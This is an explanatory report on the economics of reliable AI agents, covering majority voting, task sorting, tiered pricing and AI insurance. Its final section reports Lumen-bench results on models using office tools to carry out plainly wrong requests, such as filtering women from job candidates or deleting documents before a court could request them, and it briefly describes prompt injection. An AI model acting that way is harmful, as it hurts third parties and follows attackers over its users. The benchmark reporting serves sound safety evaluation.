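| Measure | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | A higher price per token | It still makes mistakes |
| More computation per attempt | Tokens and delay | A long run may just be a stuck one |
| Repeated attempts with a vote | A multiple of the original bill | The attempts can share a mistake |
| Automatic checks | Little per task, once someone has written them | They catch only what a program can define |
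| Human review | Wages and delay | People miss things too |
| Narrower permissions | Almost nothing to run | The agent can do less work |

Published figures suggest that the first improvements are cheap and later ones are much more expensive. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on repairing broken servers and databases, with 36 attempts per combination. The table shows four of the combinations.

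| Model | Estimated cost of all 36 attempts | Attempts with at least half marks | Perfect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 | $0.82 | 22 | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | $15.47 | 31 | 27 |
| Fable 5 | $57.82 | 33 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $193.93 | 24 | 23 |

Going from MiMo to Grok costs about $1.60 for each additional attempt that earns at least half marks. Going from Grok to Fable costs about $21, though a difference of two attempts could easily be chance. Gemini cost the most because it used about 228 million input tokens, often without getting any closer to a repair.

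The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a tier. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), DeepSeek V3 cost $0.28 per million output tokens and completed about 83% of long tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.10 and completed 45%. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) reports that the cost of the same task varied up to 16-fold between models in a test of agents that support manufacturing decisions.

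All these agents failed far more often than a guaranteed tier could allow, and the benchmarks mostly count unfinished work, not misbehaviour, so they are little help in estimating the cost of cutting failures from 1% to 0.1%. Simple arithmetic suggests that it could be high. If a person paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each task, each check costs $1. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks and the reviewer catches nine in ten failures, each prevented failure costs $111. At a 0.1% failure rate, each costs $1,111, because the reviewer has to check about ten times as many tasks to catch one.

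A provider would look for the cheapest combination of measures that meets the guaranteed failure rate. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that does this while limiting both overall failures and catastrophic ones, so a cheap set-up with rare disasters doesn't qualify. The provider would then add what it expects to pay out when it misses the guarantee, or an insurer's premium for covering those payouts.

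How the provider charges also affects how careful it is. Feng (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, finds that a fixed price per service can lead the seller to hold back computation that would have been worth its cost, while charging by the token can lead it to generate too much. A guaranteed tier would probably have a fixed price per task, so the provider would profit from skipping checks unless the penalty for the extra failures exceeded the savings.

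### When three votes are better than one

Voting looks like the easiest way to create a stricter tier. A provider runs three copies of an agent and takes the majority answer. If each copy fails on 1% of tasks, independently of the others, the majority fails with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. That is about 34 times fewer failures for three times the computing cost.

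Now let a tenth of each copy's failures be common to all three, perhaps because they misread the same ambiguous policy. All the copies fail together on 0.1% of tasks, and each fails separately on another 0.9%. The majority then fails on about

$$0.001+3(0.009)^2\approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%, four times the rate under independence. Five copies would lower it only to 0.10%, and no number of copies could go below that.

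Real models seem to share many of their errors. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether facts, solutions, programs and answers were correct. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, repeated votes from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model barely reduced losses. For models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

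Li and Hai also derive the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters:

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $p$ is each voter's accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With 99% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 0.13%. At 0.84 it is 0.56%, so endless copies of the same model wouldn't even halve the failure rate. These are extrapolations, because many of the models in the study were much less accurate than 99%.

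Adding different models can even lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. This is a problem for strict tiers, which would presumably use the most accurate models.

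The best evidence for voting comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a disk-moving puzzle into more than a million single moves and had copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, vote on each move until one answer led by three votes. The system made no mistakes. By their formula, if a model fails on 1% of steps, voting would reduce failures to about one step in 9,800 with a required lead of two votes, at roughly twice the cost, and to one in 970,000 with a lead of three, at roughly three times the cost.

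The difference probably comes from the kind of work. Each of Meyerson and colleagues' agents had the full strategy in its instructions and only one disk to move, so its errors were mostly random slips. In two runs of 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong twice. The team also discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced the errors that copies shared. Li and Hai's models had to make judgements, where a shared misconception affects every vote. For a shop's refund agent, voting might cheaply prevent arithmetic errors in the amount, but it would help much less in deciding whether a blurred photo shows a damaged kettle.

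### Saving expensive checks for dangerous tasks

Costly safety measures raise a provider's average cost much less if only a few tasks need them. If a safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive but only one task in 1,000 gets it, the average cost rises by about 10%. The provider could use several models, a human review and a long series of checks for a database migration, and skip these safeguards for a newsletter. This makes it much less likely that a provider who pays for safety measures will lose customers to one who doesn't, which is a common objection to them.

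Customers would then choose a tier for each task instead of one for all their work. A small clinic could pay the strict tier's price for the few requests that involve drug doses and the ordinary price for appointment reminders.

This depends on someone sorting the tasks accurately. In a batch of 100,000 tasks with 100 dangerous ones, a sorter that catches 95% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 2,093 tasks in total. The average cost would be about three times the ordinary cost, instead of 10% higher. The five dangerous tasks it missed would get no extra protection, so even a perfect safeguard could prevent only 95% of the harm.

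Some dangerous tasks also look harmless. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the agent had to recover a damaged database, but opening it to look for the problem could erase the records needed to repair it. 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. A sorter that treated "diagnose the fault" as safe and "delete the file" as dangerous would have missed the danger.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a related arrangement, in which a small model answers the questions where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a large one. Sending everything to the large model was usually better when a mistake cost $0.10 or more. But with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the arrangement was better for mistakes costing up to $10,000, because that model's confidence predicted its errors more accurately. The test sorted questions by difficulty,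 and danger may be harder to recognise because it depends on facts outside the question.

The deployer pays the provider more for each task labeled dangerous, so neither party is impartial about the labels. The deployer knows what its database contains, but the provider often can't see what a failure could damage.

Sorting by permission is more promising. Companies already let only a few employees use the bank account and make everyone else send a request. A deployer could likewise give payment access to a single agent on the strict tier, and have its cheaper agents ask that agent to pay. Nobody would then have to judge from the wording of a request whether it was dangerous. The deployer would still have to decide which permissions are dangerous, and the database example shows that even permission to open a file can be dangerous.

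### How much a buyer would pay

Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error as the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. It gives buyers a simple rule for choosing a tier. If the cheap tier costs $c_1$ per task and fails at rate $f_1$, and the strict tier costs $c_2$ and fails at rate $f_2$, the strict tier is worth buying when the price of error exceeds

$$\frac{c_2-c_1}{f_1-f_2}.$$

If the cheap tier costs 2 cents per task and fails 1% of the time, and the strict tier costs 11 cents and fails 0.1% of the time, the strict tier is worth buying when a failure would lose the business more than $10. A business that loses 50 cents when its agent misfiles a newsletter is better off with the cheap tier, while one that loses $200 when its agent pays a false invoice is better off with the strict tier at any price up to $1.82.

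Zellinger and Thomson found that, on hard maths questions, models that reason at length before answering were worth their higher cost once a mistake cost more than one cent. If each minute of delay cost $10, that threshold rose to $10.

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) ask what a seller should offer when some buyers lose more from errors than others and the seller can't tell which ones. Each buyer has many tasks and knows what accuracy is worth on each. Accuracy improves with the number of tokens used, but each extra token helps less than the last. The seller designs a menu of plans, and buyers reveal something about themselves by choosing one.

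A buyer's mix of tasks could be endlessly complicated, but under a standard assumption about how tokens improve accuracy, one number summarises it:

$$\theta=\left(\int_0^1 w_i^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha-\beta}}\,di\right)^{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the value of accuracy on task $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both a quarter, $\theta$ is the square root of the average squared value. A business that values accuracy at 2 on every task has $\theta=2$, and so does one that values it at 10 on 4% of its tasks and at nothing on the rest. The second business values accuracy at only 0.4 on average, but it would buy the same plan and get the same total value from it, because it can spend all its tokens on the few tasks where it values accuracy.

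These menus resemble real price lists. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article about this research, gives the example of Anthropic's subscriptions, which ran from $20 to $200 a month and gave paying users the same models with different amounts of use. Under both the model's plans and those subscriptions, customers buy computation. A seller of guaranteed failure rates would instead sell accuracy, and would bear the risk of misjudging how much computation that accuracy requires.

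### Why the cheap tier might be worse than it has to be

Bergemann and colleagues build on a 1978 analysis by economists Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen of a monopolist that sells several qualities of one product. In a small example that shows the main result, there are two groups of buyers of equal size. The first values each unit of quality at 2 and the second at 3, and a product of quality $q$ costs $q^2/2$ to make. The efficient quality, where one more unit of quality would cost as much as it is worth to the buyer, is 2 for the first group and 3 for the second.

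A seller who could identify each buyer would charge the first group 4 for the cheap version and the second group 9 for the expensive one, the full value each group places on its version. If the seller can't identify them, the second group will buy the cheap version, which it values at 6 and can get for 4. To keep that group on the expensive version, the seller has to cut its price from 9 to 7, so that the group gains the same 2 from either version.

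The seller does better by making the cheap version less attractive. If its quality is $q$, the seller can charge $2q$ for it and $9-q$ for the expensive version. The profit from one buyer in each group is

$$\left(2q-\frac{q^2}{2}\right)+\left(9-q-4.5\right)=4.5+q-\frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $q=1$.

| Seller's approach | Cheap version | Expensive version | Profit from one buyer in each group |
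|---|---|---|---|
| Identify each buyer | Quality 2 at a price of 4 | Quality 3 at a price of 9 | 6.5 |
| Offer the efficient qualities to everyone | Quality 2 at a price of 4 | Quality 3 at a price of 7 | 4.5 |
| Make the cheap version worse | Quality 1 at a price of 2 | Quality 3 at a price of 8 | 5 |

The buyers of the cheap version get half the efficient quality, even though they would gladly pay the cost of more. Bergemann and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. The seller treats the first group as if it valued quality at

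$$w_L-\frac{f_H}{f_L}(w_H-w_L)=2-1\times(3-2)=1,$$

where $w_L$ and $w_H$ are the two groups' values and $f_L$ and $f_H$ their shares of the market. If the second group were twice as large as the first, the result would be zero and the seller would drop the cheap version altogether.

In this example, lower quality saves the seller money, but sellers sometimes reduce quality even when it saves them nothing. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) found this practice in many industries. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of airlines that offered a discount only to passengers who stayed over a Saturday night. The condition didn't free up seats at busy times, but it deterred business travellers, who would pay more and wanted to be home for the weekend.

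An AI provider could do the same by leaving a nearly free check out of its cheap tier. In the next table, each agent's value is that of a completed task minus the expected loss from failures. Neither version costs the provider anything extra to run.

| | Newsletter business | Payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a completed task | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Loss from a failure | $1 | $200 |
| Value of an agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks | $0.299 | $2.80 |
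| Value of an agent that fails on 1% of tasks | $0.29 | $1.00 |

McAfee shows that selling a damaged version of a product doesn't pay if that version keeps the same share of the product's value for every customer. Here the less reliable tier keeps 97% of the value for the newsletter business but only 36% for the payments firm, so it separates the two customers well.

With five newsletter businesses for each payments firm, a provider that offered only the reliable agent would charge $2.80 and sell only to the payments firm. If it adds the worse agent at $0.29, it has to cut the price of the reliable one to $2.09, but its revenue from the six buyers rises from $2.80 to $3.54. The payments firm saves 71 cents, and the newsletter businesses get an agent they can afford. No buyer or seller is worse off, which Deneckere and McAfee found can happen with damaged goods.

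When there are ten newsletter businesses for each payments firm, a provider with only the reliable agent would sell it to everyone at $0.299. Adding the worse agent makes the payments firm pay $1.79 more, while the newsletter businesses save less than a cent and get ten times as many failures.

### Where competition helps

Rivals limit how much a provider can charge. In the example with two groups, a rival that sold quality 2 at its cost of 2 would take the first group. The original seller could then charge the second group at most 5 for quality 3, instead of 8.

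*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a marketplace that would create this kind of competition. Providers bid for each request, and the platform grades the answers to learn which providers meet the buyer's quality threshold. Over time, it sends more of the work to the cheapest qualified provider, and the price approaches the second-cheapest qualified provider's cost. If two qualified providers have costs of 1 cent and 4 cents, the buyer pays about 4 cents. In the paper's experiments, buyers sometimes paid less than under today's fixed prices, but they paid more when one provider had a large cost advantage.

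A stricter threshold leaves fewer qualified providers, so strict tiers would probably have the highest markups. If only one provider qualifies, the platform pays it the maximum allowed price. The marketplace also needs many similar tasks and reliable grading, which are hard to arrange when failures are as rare as one in 10,000.

Competition today also seems strongest at the cheap end of the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices of economy models halve every 1.1 years but finds no steady decline for flagship models. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that proprietary providers keep their pricing power for critical work, while open models take much of the cheap, high-volume work. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), the option of switching to open models can hold down prices even for customers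 who never switch.

Bergemann and colleagues' revised paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), adds competition from open-source models. According to TSE, low-value users take the open model, high-value users stay with the premium one, and the provider cuts its mid-range prices to keep the users in between. A business with rare but expensive failures would gain least from this competition, since an open model comes without a guarantee unless another company sells one.

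### When the quality is safety

An agent's failures can hurt people who never chose the tier, unlike a Saturday-night condition, which inconveniences only the traveller who accepts it. In the example with five newsletter businesses, the cheap agent leaves the provider and the payments firm a combined $1.45 better off for each round of six tasks. The harm would exceed that gain if each of the agent's failures also cost an outsider more than $29.

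Even careful estimates of the price of error can leave such losses out. Zellinger and Thomson use malpractice claims to estimate the price of a medical diagnostic error. They put the average payout at about $500,000, and their figures imply that roughly one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives about $333 per error. This is the cost to the doctor. The patient may lose far more, but a clinic that chose its tier by this number would count only the losses that end in a lawsuit.

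A provider has reasons to be more cautious about reducing safety than speed. One widely reported failure on the cheap tier could drive away buyers of the strict one, especially if both use the same model. The provider would also have to test and update the less safe version separately.

Outsiders can get some idea of whether a safety gap between tiers reflects cost by estimating the cost of extending the better protection to one more task. A human reviewer costs another dollar for each task. Training a model not to leak passwords is mostly a one-off expense, and a program that blocks refunds larger than the purchase costs almost nothing to run. A provider that kept these last two protections for its expensive tier would be making the cheap tier less safe mainly to protect the higher price.

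## Can insurance stand behind the guarantee?

Insurance can already back a guarantee when an AI system does one narrow job and someone later learns the right answer, as in fraud detection. Agents that do many kinds of work are much harder to insure. Insurers have little claims history to price them with, and one bad update could produce thousands of claims at once.

Without insurance, a guarantee is worth only what the provider can pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can't credibly promise to cover a $5 million loss, but it can pay an insurer to take on that risk. The insurer then has a reason to check the guaranteed failure rate, because its own money is at stake.

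### Insuring a performance threshold

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the product, now called aiSure, works. An AI provider promises its customer a certain level of performance. Munich Re examines how the provider built and updates the model, then uses past results to estimate how often the model will fall short. Premiums are lower for better and more stable models. If the model misses the promised level, the provider owes its customer compensation, and Munich Re covers the payment.

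Barker, a client of Munich Re's *aiSure™*, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers put up as collateral. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re backs that promise.

In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling aiSure cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. In Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026), Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, says the cover is about whether the AI's outputs are accurate and "isn't about system uptime". The AI's measured performance triggers the payment, which is meant to avoid a long investigation.

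Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each model, based on what the provider has promised its customer. Bertram's examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* are a valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 fraudulent payments averaging $300, and the detector catches only 97% of them. It misses 300 payments, which is 100 more than the guarantee allows. If the contract compensates the bank for the excess, the provider owes $30,000 and the insurer reimburses the provider.

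This is the closest existing product to an insured failure rate, but it differs from the tiers a buyer of agents might want. A detector that catches 98% of fraud still misses one fraudulent payment in 50, far more than one in 1,000. Mosaic also needs past data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Valuation and fraud models can build up that data because properties eventually sell and defrauded customers eventually complain, but a refund agent whose model and instructions change every month may never have a comparable record. Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative ones, though most of the clients it describes sell detection, prediction or valuation. Bertram says the product has claims experience but gives no figures.

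### Testing agents before insuring them

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025, is trying to make AI agents insurable by testing them first. It publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for those that meet it. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), agents that do better in the audit get better terms.

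ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first policy backed by AIUC-1 on 11 February 2026. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated documented failures, such as false statements and prompt injection, in which text the agent reads tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. ElevenLabs says a business can now insure against an agent giving a customer incorrect information. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says the policy also covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, but identifies the insurers only as "leading insurers".

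The announcement doesn't give the premium, the maximum payout or the number of tests the agents failed. Each category has about 417 tests on average, so even passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.7%. The tests are also deliberate attacks, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often an agent fails on ordinary calls.

The main criticism of AIUC is that it has too many roles. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to the companies paying them before the 2008 financial crisis.

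AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is only partly reassuring, because AIUC isn't a licensed insurer, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. A partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. A large claim would cost AIUC some income but cost its partner far more, so the partner has the stronger reason to make sure the tests are rigorous.

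AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that governments should require developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

### Pricing one task at a time

Even a well-tested agent's level of risk varies with the situation. The same command might be harmless on a test copy of a database and ruinous on the live one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes "trace-economic underwriting". Underwriting means deciding whether to insure something and at what price. Under this proposal, the insurer prices each episode, which consists of one customer's task, the log of the agent's actions (the trace) and the assets at risk.

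A program scores every action by how many things it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the log could show that the agent caused a loss. It multiplies the total by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the claim $L$. The premium is

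$$P=(1+\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(L),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L]$ is the expected claim, $\theta$ the insurer's margin, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}$ the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer needs capital to survive those cases, and $\lambda$ sets how much it charges for holding it.

In the team's worked example, an agent fixes some code that reads dates and then converts a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions change nothing, and almost all the risk comes from the conversion. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure and a loss of $29,200 if it happens, for an expected loss of $6,453. It puts the average of the worst 5% of cases at $18,327. With a 5% margin, $\lambda=0.3$ and a $50 administrative charge, the premium is

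$$1.05\times 6{,}453+0.3\times 18{,}327+50\approx \$12{,}324.$$

The figure for the worst cases looks too low. If the agent fails 22% of the time, the worst 5% of cases are all failures and should cost at least $29,200 on average, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. Either premium is far too high for one task when the paper puts the cost of a review at $80 for a typical coding business. The example is a better argument for stopping the agent before the conversion than for insuring it.

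### Who overpays under a flat price

Xu and colleagues compared their trace-based price with a flat price per product on 25,000 simulated episodes. The customers ranged from businesses that only looked things up, with average assets of $2,000 at risk, to financial firms with $250,000. The flat price differed from the expected loss by $17,700 per episode on average, and the trace-based price by $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

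All of these results rest on simulated losses, because insurers don't yet have a claims history for agents. The simulation also favours the new method, because it generates each trace from the agent's true chance of failure. The risk score therefore ranks episodes almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. On 5,000 real coding traces, its predictions of failure rated only 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the real gain in accuracy would probably be much smaller. But any flat price will overcharge customers with little to lose if others have 100 times as much at risk, so the direction of the subsidy doesn't depend on the simulation.

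The team also tested whether the scores could prevent losses, using 1,000 real traces from coding agents with dollar losses again assigned by rule. Intervening in the riskiest 18.8% of episodes cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction by intervening in 51.3% of episodes. Accurate premiums alone did not prevent any losses, because they only changed who paid.

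Experts checked 300 of the method's labels and accepted 295 unchanged. But they were reviewing suggested answers, and according to the paper, their approval doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

### When low-risk customers leave

A flat price can also drive away the customers who overpay. Economists call this adverse selection, because the people most eager to buy insurance at a given price are those likely to cost the insurer more.

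If 90 newsletter businesses each expected to lose $10 a month to agent failures, and 10 payments firms each expected to lose $1,000, an insurer charging everyone the same premium would need $109 a month from each to cover the losses. Few newsletter businesses would pay $109 to cover an expected loss of $10, so most would leave, and the premium would rise towards $1,000. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, where the remaining customers were increasingly financial firms.

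A provider that promised to compensate all losses on its strict tier at a single price would attract the customers with the most to lose, even if no insurer were involved. Service credits mostly avoid this problem by limiting the payout to a share of the bill.

Charging each customer for its own risk would stop the spiral, but the insurer would need to see the customer's logs and know roughly what the customer's assets are worth. Xu and colleagues also limit their method to agents with a defined role, such as compliance review, with fixed tasks and permissions. They argue that a general-purpose agent's past work is too varied for an insurer to use it to price the agent's next task.

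### Less care once someone else pays

Insurance creates moral hazard for the buyer as well as the provider. Suppose a shop's agent makes a $200 mistake on 1% of tasks, and a human reviewer who costs $1 per task would catch 90% of these mistakes. Without insurance, the review is worth paying for because it prevents an average of $1.80 in losses per task. With full insurance, it saves the shop nothing. The shop would have to bear at least 56% of each loss for the review to pay for itself, and a policy that left it with that much of the risk wouldn't be very attractive.

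The insurer could instead make the review a condition of cover. It would then have to check whether the shop did the reviews, perhaps only after a claim. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich warns that what a company says about its AI governance in an application can become a warranty that the insurer later uses to deny a claim. A shop that promised human review and stopped doing it without telling the insurer might pay premiums for years and then have its claim denied.

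Providers, too, have less incentive to prevent failures once an insurer covers the compensation, because another failure then costs them little until the policy comes up for renewal. A deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder must pay, would preserve some of that incentive.

### When every customer fails at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are mostly independent of each other. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1,000 in a month. The insurer expects to pay an average of $10 per business, and that average will typically vary by only about $1.

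AI failures may be correlated, striking many users together because they share a model or an update. Xu and colleagues add a probability $q$ that a common fault changes everyone's expected loss from $\mu_{\text{id}}$ to $\mu_{\text{sys}}$. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

$$q(1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{sys}}-\mu_{\text{id}})^2,$$

which doesn't shrink however many customers join. If there is also a 1% chance each month that a bad update costs every business $1,000, the expected loss roughly doubles to $20, but the standard deviation of the average rises from $1 to about $98. An insurer that collected $20 from each business would have $200,000 to pay claims of $10 million.

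An agent can meet its promised failure rate even if all its failures happen at once. If it failed on every task for nine hours and worked perfectly for the rest of the year, its failure rate would be about 0.1%, assuming steady use. Customers could all get the rate they paid for and still make all their claims on the same day.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. It recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses that could hit many policyholders at once, such as those caused by a failure at a model provider. That may keep insurers solvent, but it would leave a deployer without cover for one of the failures it can do least to prevent. The provider might be unable to pay either, because its other customers would be making claims too.

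Insurers can also limit their payouts. Armilla, which sells AI liability cover through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, offers up to $25 million per customer but no more than $5 million per model. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds (investments that lose money if a disaster happens) and government backing.

Higher premiums reduce the insurer's risk of losing money but don't eliminate it. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, premiums with $\lambda=0.3$, as in the database example, covered the insurer's claims and costs only 24% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 increased this to 80%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

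Trout and colleagues also doubt that insurers can wait for better claims data, because the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They want insurers to use performance tests instead. They think that, with enough cooperation, insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. The lead author and several co-authors work at AIUC, which would benefit from that growth, but other co-authors work at large insurers.

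### What ordinary policies are dropping

Most AI risk currently falls under policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent cover. A business's general liability policy might pay when its AI agent injures someone, because nobody thought to exclude such injuries. But the insurer may not have charged for the risk, and the two sides may disagree about whether the policy applies.

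Insurers have begun to remove that cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (harms such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates insurers' concern with a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

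The exclusion could reach well beyond mistakes by autonomous agents. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later injury, the insurer might refuse the whole claim. Rosanes reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage found 4,078 state records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. The records show where insurers may use an exclusion, but they don't measure how many customers have one in their policies.

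Brokers are pushing back against broad AI exclusions. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said such an exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said there had been very few claims so far. But *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, from Insurance Business, cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. Both could be true if most of the losses were small or the clients didn't claim for them.

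Some insurers, however, are adding explicit AI cover to professional and cyber policies, and the law firm Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now. But cyber policies mainly address break-ins and data breaches, so they may not cover an agent that misreads a company's refund rules.

### Whose loss each policy pays

"AI insurance" can protect very different people, depending on the policy.

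| Cover | Who holds it | Whose loss it pays |
|---|---|---|
| aiSure for contractual liabilities | Provider | The buyer's, through the provider's guarantee |
| aiSure for financial losses | Deployer | The deployer's own |
| aiSure for AI liabilities | Provider or deployer | The cost of legal claims against the holder |
| AIUC-1-backed liability cover | AI vendor or its customer | Claims after an agent fails |
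| Armilla's liability cover | Insured business | Mostly claims by third parties |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Any business | Injury and damage to others, unless generative AI was involved |

Only the insurance in the first row directly backs a provider's promised failure rate, and it doesn't protect third parties. For example, if the fraud detector guaranteed to catch 98% of fraud misses too much, the bank gets compensation. But if it blocks an honest customer's rent payment, that doesn't count as a failure under the threshold, and the customer gets nothing from the policy. The provider could even make a payout less likely by blocking more payments.

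Liability cover is more useful to third parties, but it protects the policyholder first. The injured person generally has to show that the business is legally responsible, which can be difficult when an AI system made the mistake. The insurer may also pay for lawyers to fight the claim.

CG 40 47 mostly removes insurance payments that would have gone to people outside the contract. If a small contractor's AI-assisted design leads to a collapse that injures a passer-by, the passer-by could win in court and still collect very little, because the insurer owes nothing and the contractor can't afford to pay.

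## Are cheaper AI systems less safe today?

Cheaper AI models misbehave more often on average, but price doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will behave. In a comparison of 30 models, the most expensive ones all behaved well, while the cheaper ones ranged from nearly perfect to terrible. There is much less evidence on cheaper access to the same model, such as a free account or a compressed copy, and the results are mixed.

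### How 30 models handled bad requests

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models office tools and asked them to do things that were plainly wrong. The 108 requests included filtering women out of a list of job candidates and deleting documents before a court could ask for them. The tools were ordinary, such as a function for sorting candidates, so their names didn't reveal the danger.

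The team wrote the requests in Portuguese and had Claude translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had six versions, five of which added social pressure, and was tested with two sets of instructions. That made 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in total. A trial counted as harmful if the model used a tool to carry out the request, even if its reply included an objection.

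The team then grouped the models by their API price per million tokens, giving output tokens three times the weight of input tokens.

| Price tier | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (up to $0.28) | 9 | 2.53% | 8.13% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| Low ($0.32 to $0.98) | 7 | 6.03% | 12.90% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| Mid ($1.14 to $2.28) | 8 | 4.34% | 9.95% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
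| Premium (above $2.28) | 6 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0.00% to 1.50% |

The median rate of harmful actions in the premium tier was about a fifteenth of the budget tier's, but the two tiers in between did worse than the budget tier. The rank correlation between price and harmful actions was −0.38, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that a more expensive model always acted harmfully less often. Ten of the 24 models below the premium tier acted harmfully in less than 1% of trials. Google's Gemma 4 31B, at $0.32, had a rate of 0.23%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost 20 times as much and had a rate of 1.50%.

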